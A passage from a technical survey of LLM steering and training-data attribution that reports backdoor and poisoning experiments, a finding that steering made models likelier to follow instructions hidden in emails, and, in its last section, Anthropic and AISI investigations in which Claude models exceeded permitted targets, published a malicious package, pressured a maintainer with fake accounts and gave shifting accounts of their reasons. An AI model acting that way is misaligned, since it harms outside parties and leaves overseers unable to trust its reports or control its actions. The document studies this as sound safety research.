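For example, if $h = (3,4)$ and $\lambda v_l = (3,0)$, the sum is $(6,4)$, with a length of about 7.2. Rescaling the sum to the original length of 5 gives about $(4.2, 2.8)$, which points in a different direction from $h$.

GrAInS makes this change at every layer and every token position, with the same vectors for every prompt. Nguyen and colleagues criticise older methods for ignoring the influence of particular tokens, but GrAInS also treats all tokens alike once it has built the vectors. The token scores affect only the direction of the change. Because the vectors are fixed, the model doesn't have to compute attribution while it generates text. In the paper's speed test, steering slowed the model by less than 4%.

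### The sign of a principal component

A principal component defines a line but not a direction along it, so if $v$ is the first component, $-v$ is equally valid, and software may return either. Suppose that the correct components at some layer are $v^+ = (1,0)$ and $v^- = (0,1)$, so that the steering vector should be $v^+ - v^- = (1,-1)$. If the software returns $(0,-1)$ for $v^-$, the result is $(1,1)$. Along the second axis, this vector would push towards the unwanted behaviour instead of away from it.

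Nguyen and colleagues don't explain how they choose the signs. Tuning the strength $\lambda$ can't fix the problem, because it multiplies the whole vector and can't flip only one of its two parts. They also say that the vector points from desirable to undesirable behaviour, but that adding it steers the model away from undesirable behaviour. A simple solution would be to flip any component that points away from the average of its 50 vectors. The code may do something like this, since the method would be unlikely to work so well with random signs.

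Standard principal component analysis subtracts the average before finding the main direction. If two prompts give the shifts $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, their average, $(3,0)$, is the shift they share. Subtracting it leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, so the first component is perpendicular to the shared shift. Without the subtraction, the first component would be $(1,0)$. The paper doesn't specify which version it uses.

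Averaging the vectors would avoid both problems. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-7B and reported 56.17% accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The unsteered model scored 51.41% and steering with the principal component gave 59.85%, so averaging achieved more than half of the principal component's gain.

### What steering with GrAInS achieves

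The main tests on text models also include Toxigen, which concerns toxicity, and FaithEval, which checks whether a model sticks to a given text. MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, measures side effects. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

| Method | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | FaithEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.15 | 51.19 | 68.00 | 69.27 |
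| LoRA fine-tuning | 40.67 | 58.78 | 69.93 | 67.69 |
| In-context vectors (ICV) | 39.67 | 59.07 | 68.65 | 69.18 |
| Contrastive activation addition (CAA) | 44.62 | 58.89 | 69.32 | 51.49 |
| GrAInS | 47.37 | 60.98 | 70.94 | 69.15 |

GrAInS raises the TruthfulQA score by 13.22 percentage points. Its gain on Toxigen is less clear. It is 9.79 points in these results, but Nguyen and colleagues give 9.89 in their introduction and 7.79 in their discussion. A later comparison starts from a lower unsteered accuracy, 48.10%, which would make the gain almost 13 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, GrAInS gains 8.44 points on TruthfulQA and 7.08 on Toxigen, but LoRA does slightly better than GrAInS on FaithEval.

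Comparing GrAInS with CAA shows how much of the gain depends on token scores. CAA steers with the usual difference between average activations, and it gains 10.47 points on TruthfulQA without any attribution. Over the three tasks, GrAInS beats CAA by an average of 2.2 points on Llama and 2.6 on Qwen.

Nguyen and colleagues report no error bars. They test on about 690 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. GrAInS's lead over CAA on any one task could be partly luck, but GrAInS leads on all three tasks with both models.

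### Choosing the tokens at random

Nguyen and colleagues also tested directly whether the token scores help. They kept the rest of the method and changed how it selects tokens on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Tokens chosen by | TruthfulQA | Average of three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 34.15 | 50.08 |
| Random choice | 38.47 | 52.81 |
| Plain gradients | 41.68 | 55.36 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy inputs) | 45.06 | 58.17 |
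| Integrated gradients | 47.37 | 59.75 |

Choosing tokens at random gives less than a third of the average gain, so attribution matters within GrAInS. Better-founded attribution methods also give better steering. This is some of the most direct evidence that the quality of an explanation affects how well a fix works.

The random control may have been at a disadvantage, though. If both groups of tokens are random, $v^+$ and $v^-$ should lie along roughly the same line, so subtracting them either cancels most of the vector or doubles it, depending on the arbitrary signs. CAA is arguably a fairer control because it makes sensible use of the same examples without attribution. Its average is 57.61, well above that of GrAInS with plain gradients. A steering vector built from token scores therefore needs good scores just to match the standard method.

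On a separate set of questions, accuracy was highest with three selected tokens on Llama and five on Qwen, and fell as more were selected. The lower-ranked tokens apparently added more noise than useful information.

### Choosing a true answer and writing one

The text tests in the main comparison are all multiple choice. To do well, a model only has to give the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones, which is close to what the objective $f$ measures. A model could pass such a test and still give false or toxic answers to open-ended questions.

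Nguyen and colleagues ran two tests of free text. On TruthfulQA, they counted an answer as correct if its wording was closer to a true reference answer than to a false one. GrAInS raised Llama's score from 38.19% to 47.91%, but LoRA reached 46.81%, ICV 46.60% and CAA 46.52%, so GrAInS led these methods by only about one point. The measure is also crude, since adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning but barely changes its wording.

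The second test is more convincing because it measures the behaviour people want to change, on a dataset that played no part in building the vector. Nguyen and colleagues built the vector from Toxigen and tested it on RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of sentence openings that models may continue with toxic text. Qwen's toxicity score fell from 4.18 to 1.15, compared with 2.89 for CAA.

GrAInS also works on models that accept images, where it treats patches of the picture as tokens and selects the top 20 instead of the top three. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, it lowered the share of answers that describe something absent from the picture from 62.4% to 51.4%. On Qwen2.5-VL, LoRA did better than GrAInS, lowering this share to 46.1% compared with 47.3%. Using image and text tokens together worked better than using either alone on a safety test.

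### Which words a steering effect depends on

Researchers can also apply token attribution to the steering itself. In *Deep Noir*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.2-1B to classify emails as spam or legitimate, using a system that automatically chooses the layer, attention heads and steering strength. They then asked which words in an email affect how well the steering works.

Let $g(x)$ be the difference between the logits for the two classes. The steering effect on a prompt, and the score of token $i$, are

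$$E(x) = g_{\text{steered}}(x) - g_{\text{unsteered}}(x), \qquad T_i = E(x) - E(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ has a padding token in place of token $i$. Suppose that steering raises the gap from 1 to 3 on an email that contains "refinance", but only from 0.4 to 1.2 without that word. The steering effect falls from 2 to 0.8, so "refinance" gets a score of 1.2. Ordinary token ablation on the unsteered model would give it $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$.

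The two scores measure different things. $T_i$ is nonzero only if the word and the steering vector interact. If steering always added 2 to the gap, for example, every $T_i$ would be zero, even for a word that decides the classification.

Bobe and colleagues report high scores for words that structure the prompt, such as "classification:", and for content words such as "refinance", "online" and "smtp" (an email protocol). They conclude that the vector strengthens features the model already uses. That finding would be useful because it would connect a representation-level intervention to specific words.

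The evidence for this claim is thin. Bobe and colleagues give examples from one small model and one dataset but report no scores, so a reader can't tell how much larger these effects were than the rest. Any word can also change the steering effect through layer normalisation, because the same vector has more influence on a representation with a smaller norm. Repeating the test with a random vector of the same norm would show whether the listed words matter to this vector in particular. Bobe and colleagues also call the scores Shapley values, but they removed one token at a time, so redundant words could have received low scores.

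### Side effects

CAA lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy by 17.78 points, while GrAInS lowered it by only 0.12. Other results from Nguyen and colleagues suggest that GrAInS preserves accuracy because it rescales the activations, although they credit its selection of tokens by attribution. ICV, an older method that also rescales the activations but doesn't use attribution, lowered accuracy by just 0.09 points. When they removed the rescaling from GrAInS, Qwen's MMLU accuracy fell from 74.29% to 70.65%, and an image model's accuracy on a similar test fell from 58.13% to 49.96%.

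Rescaling therefore provides much of the protection for other abilities. The main failure Nguyen and colleagues observed was steering too weak to change the answer. They suspect that a single strength is too low for some prompts, and suggest adjusting it for each one.

Side effects also depend on which behaviour is steered. Bobe and colleagues found that steering for sentiment changed MMLU accuracy by at most 4 points on three small models. Steering for spam changed it by −9.5 points on Llama, −2.5 on Gemma and +8.5 on OLMo. All three models scored close to chance on MMLU, and the test had only 200 questions, so much of the variation could be noise. Mistral-7B also lost 10 points when steered for spam. Steering can weaken other safeguards too. It made all three small models more likely to follow instructions hidden in an email, although it made Mistral-7B less likely to.

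### Which tokens to steer, and when

GrAInS steers at every position as the model generates text. When Nguyen and colleagues steered only the last token of the prompt, Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 59.85% to 53.86%. But steering at every position also affects text that is already as intended, which can make it less fluent for little benefit.

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, treat this as a problem of spending a budget. They allow steering on a fixed share of the tokens the model writes and compare rules for choosing them:

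$$h'_t = h_t + m_t\,\alpha v$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if the rule selects token $t$ and 0 otherwise. The vector $v$ combines ten SAE features, chosen because they are more active in texts with a given behaviour than in neutral texts. A feature's activity can be a poor guide to its effect, but every rule uses the same vector, so the comparison between rules is still fair in that respect.

The simpler rule, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), measures how much each token's representation already points in the desired direction, then steers the tokens furthest from the target.

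Their second rule, CLABS, also remembers the preceding text. If $\hat s_t$ is the current alignment in standard deviations and $s^*$ is the desired level, it computes the shortfall $e_t$, a running average $\bar e_t$ and the probability $p_t$ of steering:

$$e_t = s^* - \hat s_t, \qquad \bar e_t = (1-\beta)\,\bar e_{t-1} + \beta e_t, \qquad p_t = p_0 + \kappa_p e_t + \kappa_i \bar e_t$$

CLABS limits $p_t$ to the range from 0 to 1 and sets $p_0$ to stay within the budget. The main experiments use $\kappa_p = 1$ and $\kappa_i = \beta = 0.2$. If the text stays half a standard deviation short of the target, the two terms eventually add 0.60 to $p_0$. If it alternates between half a standard deviation short and half above, they add only about 0.51 on the tokens that fall short. The memory therefore shifts some of the budget from brief dips to lasting drift, but most of the decision still depends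 on the current token.

Eshraghi and colleagues tested the rules on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, steering the models to reduce toxicity or to express fear or sadness. CFP and CLABS changed the behaviour most in all six combinations of model and goal. With the smallest budgets, their effect was two to three times as large as with randomly chosen tokens. Steering where the model was most uncertain about the next token worked poorly when the budget was small. For fear and sadness, CLABS achieved 89% to 92% of the effect of steering every token while steering only about half of them.

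A separate test on Gemma measured what each part of CLABS contributes. With a budget of half the tokens, random steering reduced toxicity by 0.12, the running average alone by 0.15, the current token alone by 0.21, and the two together by 0.24. The standard deviations were 0.02 to 0.03, so using the current token clearly helps, while adding the running average helps only slightly.

A limit on steered activations may exaggerate the advantage over random steering. To prevent extreme activations, Eshraghi and colleagues keep each steered representation's component along $v$ between 0 and 40. On Gemma, the push for fear has a strength of 30, so, ignoring their other corrections, a token at 0 moves the full 30 units, but a token already at 30 can move only 10. Rules that choose tokens poorly aligned with $v$ can therefore produce a larger total push with the same number of tokens. This probably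 doesn't explain all of the advantage, because CFP and CLABS also did best on Llama, where the pushes for fear and sadness were at most 3 units and the upper limit should matter less.

Choosing the tokens well also reduced the damage to the text. Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma to be less toxic while it followed ordinary instructions, and had two AI models judge the responses against unsteered ones. A preference above 50% means the judge usually favoured the steered response. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, so lower values indicate more fluent text.

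| Intervention | Perplexity | Preference, GPT-5 mini | Preference, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | – | – |
| Instruction in the prompt | 23.5 | 42.4% | 46.3% |
| Steering every token | 41.2 | 43.2% | 44.9% |
| Steering a random half | 30.2 | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| Steering half with CFP | 24.5 | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| Steering half with CLABS | 23.9 | 56.2% | 55.6% |

The prompt instruction does badly here, unlike in Amara and colleagues' harm test. Its length, strictness and focus on avoiding toxic text may have interfered with the model's responses to ordinary requests.

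Good timing can't stop steering from making responses worse when the behaviour itself conflicts with the task. Fear, for example, often makes an answer to an ordinary question worse. Eshraghi and colleagues used CFP to steer Gemma towards fear. With a budget of 20% of the tokens, the responses were about as good as unsteered ones, but with a budget of 80%, the judges preferred them only 42% to 44% of the time. The text was still more fluent than with constant steering.

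These rules all select tokens by how far the text is from the target, whereas token attribution would select the tokens that most influence what follows. These could be different tokens. For example, the first words of a response might be neutral in tone and still determine whether the model refuses or complies. Steering them could have a large effect even if CFP ranked them as well aligned, but Eshraghi and colleagues did not test a rule based on attribution.

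## Tracing bad outputs to training examples and phrases

Steering and attribution to the prompt don't examine how the model was trained. But if a model answers that the chemical symbol for silver is Na, the error may come from its training data, and anyone who plans to retrain the model needs to know which examples to remove or correct. Training-data attribution ranks training examples by their influence on an output.

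The direct way to measure an example's influence is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Doing this for every example would take thousands of training runs, so researchers usually estimate the result with influence functions. Let $f$ be the quantity to explain, such as the log-probability of the wrong answer, and let $\mathcal L(z)$ be the training loss on example $z$. The estimated effect of giving $z$ slightly more weight in training is

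$$I_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal L(z)$$

where $\theta$ contains all the trained parameters and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive score means that more weight on $z$ would make the wrong answer more likely.

### From parameters to activations

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* that gradients over all parameters are a poor basis for this comparison. They require too much storage. If a developer trains all the parameters of Llama 2 7B, a single gradient takes up 25.1 GB, so 5,000 examples would need about 125 TB. The gradients are also noisy, because one example's effect spreads thinly over billions of weights, and a change to a single weight has no clear connection to the behaviour. Response length also distorts the scores. The gradient for a response is an average over its tokens, and short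 responses tend to have larger gradients, so a method that multiplies gradients may rank short responses highly whatever their content.

Their method, Representation Gradient Tracing (RepT), uses the gradient with respect to the activations at one layer, which takes up only 14 KB per example on the same model. To choose the layer, RepT runs a small set of examples through the model and compares each layer's representations with those of the previous layer. It picks the layer where the similarity is lowest, or the last layer if there is no single minimum. The choice of layer hardly affected the search for harmful examples but mattered more for factual errors. The last layer usually worked well.

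RepT then gives each example a signature made of two vectors:

$$s(z) = [\,r(z)\,;\,g(z)\,]$$

Here $r(z)$ is the representation of the last prompt token, the first position that can contain information from the whole prompt. The vector $g(z)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation of the first response token. It describes how the activations would have to change at the start of the response to make that response more or less likely. The influence score is the cosine similarity between the signatures of a training example and the bad output:

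$$\mathrm{score} = \frac{s(z_{\text{train}})\cdot s(z_{\text{test}})}{\lVert s(z_{\text{train}})\rVert\,\lVert s(z_{\text{test}})\rVert}$$

Suppose that the wrong answer about silver has $r = (1,0)$ and $g = (0,1)$, and that the training data contain three candidates with these made-up vectors:

| Training example | $r$ | $g$ | Score from $r$ alone | Score from $g$ alone | Score from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
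| Wrong answer about silver | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correct answer about silver | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer about another topic | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The combined score for the wrong answer about silver is $(0.8 + 0.8)/(\sqrt2\cdot\sqrt2) = 0.8$, which correctly ranks it first. The representation alone ranks the correct answer about silver first, because the question is the same, and the gradient alone ranks the unrelated error first.

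This depends on the two vectors having similar lengths. If every gradient were 100 times smaller, the correct answer about silver would score 0.9998 and the wrong one 0.80, so the gradient would no longer affect the ranking. The published formula joins the vectors without rescaling them.

To find phrases within a high-scoring example, RepT rescales the gradient at each response token to length 1, written $\hat g$, and gives training token $j$ the score

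$$t_j = \Big(\sum_i \hat g_i^{\,\text{test}}\Big)\cdot \hat g_j^{\,\text{train}}$$

In the published illustration, a model answers that element 47 is Na, and the scores highlight "Na" in training answers about Roman coins and about a metal that can be drawn into wire. Li and colleagues call the highlighted token the direct cause of the error. Their evidence is a heatmap of a few examples, and they didn't measure how often the token scores find the right phrase.

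### Almost perfect precision on planted examples

Li and colleagues tested RepT by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B on ordinary instruction data mixed with bad examples. In the harmful-data task, they comply with dangerous requests. In the backdoor task, the prefix "TY" triggers an insult. In the knowledge task, the answers replace silver (Ag) with Na, or Canada with Korea.

The bad examples had a strong effect. For instance, models fine-tuned on data that included them gave harmful responses to 99% to 100% of held-out harmful requests, compared with 0.5% to 11% after fine-tuning on clean data alone. The researchers compared RepT with six methods based on parameter gradients: influence functions, DataInf, TracIn, RapidIn, LESS and LoGra. For n planted examples, the table shows the share of the n top-ranked examples that were planted. The ranges cover the three models.

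| Task | Planted examples | RepT | Best other method | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data | 250 of 5,000 | 97–99% | 24–29% | 5% |
| Backdoor | 250 of 5,000 | over 99% | 5–8% | 5% |
| Silver → Na | 100 of 1,000 | 94–98% | 39–53% | 10% |
| Canada → Korea | 100 of 1,000 | 88–92% | 34–45% | 10% |

The gap is smaller when only a few examples are needed. Among the top ten for silver on Qwen, influence functions reached 97.5% and RepT 98.6%. When all of Llama 2 7B's parameters were trainable, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140. LESS was slightly faster on Llama 2 70B with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, but its precision in the top 100 was 38%, compared with 98.5% for RepT.

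These tasks may be easier than they look, because the planted examples and the test prompts share an obvious property that most of the clean data lacks. Searching the training data for "TY" would find every backdoor example. A method that groups questions by topic could find the errors about silver without detecting that the answers are wrong. The researchers didn't include a text search in the comparison or add correct answers about silver to see whether RepT would rank them below the wrong ones.

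In the component test, Li and colleagues checked whether both parts of the signature are necessary. On the harmful-data task, using the representation and gradient together retrieved planted examples more precisely than using either alone, for all three models. Using the features of all tokens instead of the two selected positions made the results worse. The test is direct evidence that combining the representation and gradient helps retrieve harmful examples. But both come from inside the model, so the test doesn't show that adding a token score to a representation-level method helps. RepT's own token score uses only the gradients. Li and colleagues also didn't repeat the component test on the other two tasks, where topic and error might play different roles.

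### When most of a document is irrelevant

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a harder test. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. Each fact appears in $N$ differently worded documents of roughly 240 tokens. They also added distractors, which are lines of about 12 tokens that copy the wording of the test question and contain the right value but concern a different function. Recall@$N$ is the share of a fact's $N$ documents that a method ranks among its top $N$.

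Grad-Dot scores a document by taking the dot product of its parameter gradient and the question's. In a test with 50 facts, 50 documents per fact and an equal number of distractors, its Recall@$N$ was 0.01, no better than chance. A document's gradient averages over all its tokens, and Yu and colleagues found that the few tokens that state the fact have little effect on this average. Keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised recall to 0.30.

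To recover the rest, they had to change the loss as well. Language models usually train with cross-entropy, $\mathcal L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. Yu and colleagues computed the gradients from the negative log-odds, $\mathcal L_{\text{nlo}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The two are related by

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{nlo}}$$

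When the model predicts a fact's key token with a probability of 0.99, the cross-entropy gradient is only 1% of the log-odds gradient, so the best-learned tokens contribute almost nothing to the score. The new loss alone raised recall to 0.35, and adding the ten-token limit raised recall to 1.00.

Irrelevant tokens aren't the only reason that averaging fails. These are Grad-Dot's results with distractors, averaged over values of $N$ from 1 to 50:

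| Document score | Cross-entropy | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Sum over all tokens | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Average over the top ten tokens | 0.14 | 0.99 |

The sum reaches 0.85 with the log-odds loss even though it includes every irrelevant token. Much of the damage therefore comes from dividing by length, which shrinks a 240-token document's score about twenty times as much as a 12-token distractor's.

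On a second task, where documents teach rules for sorting objects, the same changes raised the best gradient method's score only from 0.19 to 0.55. BM25, a standard search method based on matching words, found every relevant document.

RepT, which Yu and colleagues didn't test, avoids the averaging problem by using only two token positions. It performs worse with all tokens, which fits their account of dilution. But fixed positions can miss evidence in the middle of a long document. At the last layer, no later attention mixes positions, so the gradient in RepT's signature depends on the prediction of a single token near the start of the response. In "The element found at position 47 on the periodic table is Na", the error is "Na", at the end, so the gradient doesn't depend on the prediction of the wrong token.

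The benchmark included RepSim, which compares only last-token representations, like the $r$ half of RepT's signature. Its average recall was 0.10 on the function task and 0.00 with distractors. The distractors look like the question, so a method that relies on prompt similarity ranks them first. RepT's gradient might correct this, as in the silver example, but the planted-data tasks contained no such distractors.

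### Removing the examples and retraining

Li and colleagues didn't test whether removing the examples RepT found and retraining the models would fix their behavior. Removing every harmful example would probably work in their experiments, since the models behaved much better after fine-tuning on clean data. But on Qwen, RepT's 250 top-ranked examples included all but about eight of the 250 harmful ones on average, and earlier research suggests that a few harmful examples can be enough to weaken a model's safety training.

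Yu and colleagues did retrain, although they measured factual accuracy instead of an unwanted behaviour. They trained mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, on about 1.56 million examples and chose 50 facts that it had learned. They then retrained it without 11,522 of the examples. Accuracy on the 50 facts fell by 30 percentage points when they removed the examples that the influence method EK-FAC ranked highest, or by 46 after both of their changes. It fell by only 9 points when they removed all 11,522 examples labelled as stating the facts.

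An example that states a fact may therefore matter less than one that teaches the model how to answer that kind of question. The log-odds rankings also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same kind by 8 to 15 points, which is consistent with this explanation. This possibility also limits what precision on planted data can show. In RepT's tests, the planted examples caused the behaviour as a group, but finding them doesn't show which ones mattered or how many a developer would have to remove.

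*DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for data attribution, also measures how removing training examples changes unwanted behaviour. It includes models trained on planted false facts in which one entity replaces another, such as Canada in place of Italy. Removing the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity and retraining made the models repeat the false facts less often.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, studied a problem that no one had deliberately introduced. The open model OLMo 2 7B refuses certain harmful requests but sometimes complies if the user adds a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". Its developers had trained it on 378,341 pairs of responses, each with one preferred and one rejected, and in some pairs the preferred response complied with a harmful request.

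For each pair, Xiao and Aranguri subtracted the average activations of the rejected response from those of the preferred one. They ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the average difference between harmful and harmless responses to 150 prompts. They then removed the top pairs, or swapped their preferred and rejected responses, and retrained the model. The model trained on the unmodified data gave harmful responses in 7.63% of cases.

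| Pairs chosen by | 3,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.78% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| AI judge of toxicity | 3.48% | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| Activations | 5.13% | 2.86% | 1.66% |

The activation method does best with 30,000 pairs, but with 3,000 it does worse than gradients and the AI judge. Some of the smaller differences could be noise between training runs, since removing 12,000 random pairs gave a rate of 8.18%. Removing pairs had little effect on maths and instruction-following scores, but swapping them lowered the maths score from 72.5% to about 68%, even when the pairs were random.

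This method averages over all response tokens, which hid the signal in Yu and colleagues' test. Averaging probably does less harm here because compliance or refusal affects the whole response, whereas a wrong chemical symbol is a single word.

Removing influential training examples doesn't always work. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters decline unanswerable questions more often. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the fine-tuning data. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the responses in those examples with statements that the question has no reliable answer consistently made the models decline more often, and worked better than rewriting random examples.

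In a safety test on OLMo2-7B, deleting the examples with the most negative influence on refusal left the score on one set of harmful prompts almost unchanged, at 0.784 compared with 0.792. Rewriting the examples with the most positive influence as refusals raised the score to 0.880, compared with 0.795 for rewriting random examples. But rewriting the most influential examples also made the model refuse more harmless requests, and its score on a test of these fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

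One possible reason deletion had a weak effect is that the remaining 97.5% of the data teaches the same behaviour. Influence functions also predict the effect of a tiny change in a training example's weight, while deletion is a large change. Xiao and Aranguri removed a larger share of the data, about 8%, and many of their top-ranked pairs explicitly rewarded the behaviour they wanted to reduce.

Luo and colleagues' results suggest that correcting training examples is more promising than deleting them, and phrase-level attribution could help find the errors to correct. Li and colleagues suggest using RepT's token scores to correct errors within an example, for instance by changing "Na" back to "Ag". Testing this would mean correcting the highlighted phrases, retraining the model and checking whether it gives the right answer. A useful control would change the same number of randomly chosen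 words in the same examples.

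## Explaining real incidents: Anthropic's investigations of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic had to explain harmful behaviour whose cause nobody knew, whereas in most of the training-data experiments, researchers knew what had gone wrong and had often planted the cause themselves.

On 9 September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions named a fictional target and stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into an unrelated system and stopped when it recognised a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and an early version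 of Claude Opus 4.6 entered a third party's system after failing to abort its task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident in July during a test in which it deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on 23 October, reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm.

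In July, Anthropic described the first three of its own incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have mistaken real targets for part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September because the only evidence for it was what the models had written about their beliefs. Closing the connection would solve most of the problem if the models had made an honest mistake, but their training would also need to change if they had reasoned their way to whatever conclusion let them continue.

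Anthropic also agreed to an independent investigation of the four incidents by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR.

### What the models wrote and answered

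Anthropic's main evidence is the reasoning that the models wrote between actions. Mythos 5 encountered many signs of the real internet and usually described them as part of a simulation. To test whether it could recognise such signs, Anthropic showed each piece of output to a fresh copy of the model without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In the original transcript, the model had clearly called only about 1% real, treated 72% as simulated, and ignored the question for the rest. For the internal research model, fresh copies judged 66% of the outputs to be real, while the model had clearly called 31% real in the original transcript, during a period when it was testing whether the internet was real.

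Anthropic concludes that the context biased how the models interpreted the evidence. But part of the gap could be reasonable, because the fresh copies hadn't seen the instructions, which wrongly stated that there was no internet access. A model that relies on this statement should need more evidence before it calls anything real. The comparison is also between answers to a direct question and remarks that the model made unprompted.

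Anthropic then paused the transcripts at many points and inserted questions. Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. This share fell to about 15% over the next 180 actions and was near zero when the model published the package. Acknowledgement rose from 13% to 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read. When the model admitted some risk and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

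Opus 4.7 gave a different account. 89% of the time, it said its target was a real company, and 75% of the time, it said it had permission to access the system. When Anthropic asked who had granted that permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always conceded that the permission did not. This follow-up hints at the right answer, and Anthropic found that the wording of questions influenced the responses.

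Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than its other evidence because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But both depend on the model knowing why it acted and reporting it honestly, which is what the investigation was trying to establish.

From the transcripts alone, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real. Anthropic also inferred that the model was indifferent to the question, because in five passages it wrote that its next step would work either way. For the early version of Opus 4.6, Anthropic used only the transcript and follow-up questions. This model never described its environment as simulated or questioned whether it had permission, but it tried to give up eight times. Anthropic considers this incident less worrying than the other three.

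### Changing what the model had read

Anthropic also edited the context, reran the models from chosen points in the transcripts, and used another model to judge what they did next. This resembles token ablation, except that the edits add or replace whole statements and the output is an action.

| Model | Change to the context | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs of a real system, such as security certificates | It wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs instead of 11%, but still acted outside the test environment in about 45% |
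| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder of the permitted targets just before the action | It stopped in 90% of runs |
| Mythos 5 | Added the same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped in 40% of runs |
| Internal model | Replaced the real company's name with a fictional one | It stopped in 0% of runs instead of 5.5% |
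| Internal model | Inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real | It stopped in 100% of runs |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company had existed for years | It accessed the target in 67% of runs instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice from the target that access was not permitted | It accessed the target in 23% of runs, mostly just to read pages |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | It never accessed the target |

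For Opus 4.7, the written reasoning, the answers and the edited runs all indicate that the model knew the company was real and acted because it assumed it had permission. For Mythos 5, the edited runs contradict the model's own account that it acted because it thought the internet was simulated. If that account were correct, evidence that changed what the model wrote about whether the internet was simulated should also have changed what it did, but only an explicit statement changed its actions.

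The fading effect of the reminder suggests one reason. Anthropic suspects that the models tend to continue what they have recently been doing, which can override an earlier instruction. In the earlier maths examples, too, the last lines of the model's reasoning had more direct influence than the prompt. But the edited runs may exaggerate this tendency because they start from transcripts in which the model was already misbehaving.

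The internal model's decision to stop was partly luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the unedited reruns. But when the instructions allowed it to abandon the task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its original target. The lack of that option therefore seems to have contributed to its behaviour.

AISI found a similar mismatch in simulated versions of its own incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the attack rate did not fall when the researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, edited to state that the target was a real person unconnected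 with the test.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an explicit statement stopped Mythos 5. The statement's position may explain the difference. Anthropic placed it right before the action, whereas a model can act for many turns after a summary. The tasks also differed.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's reruns from one point in the AISI transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. This suggests that something about Mythos 5 contributed to the attack, although AISI found similar problems in models from several companies.

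### Turning activations into text

Written reasoning and edited runs can't directly show what a model represented but didn't write. To look for this, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), a method it had introduced in May. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how NLAs work.

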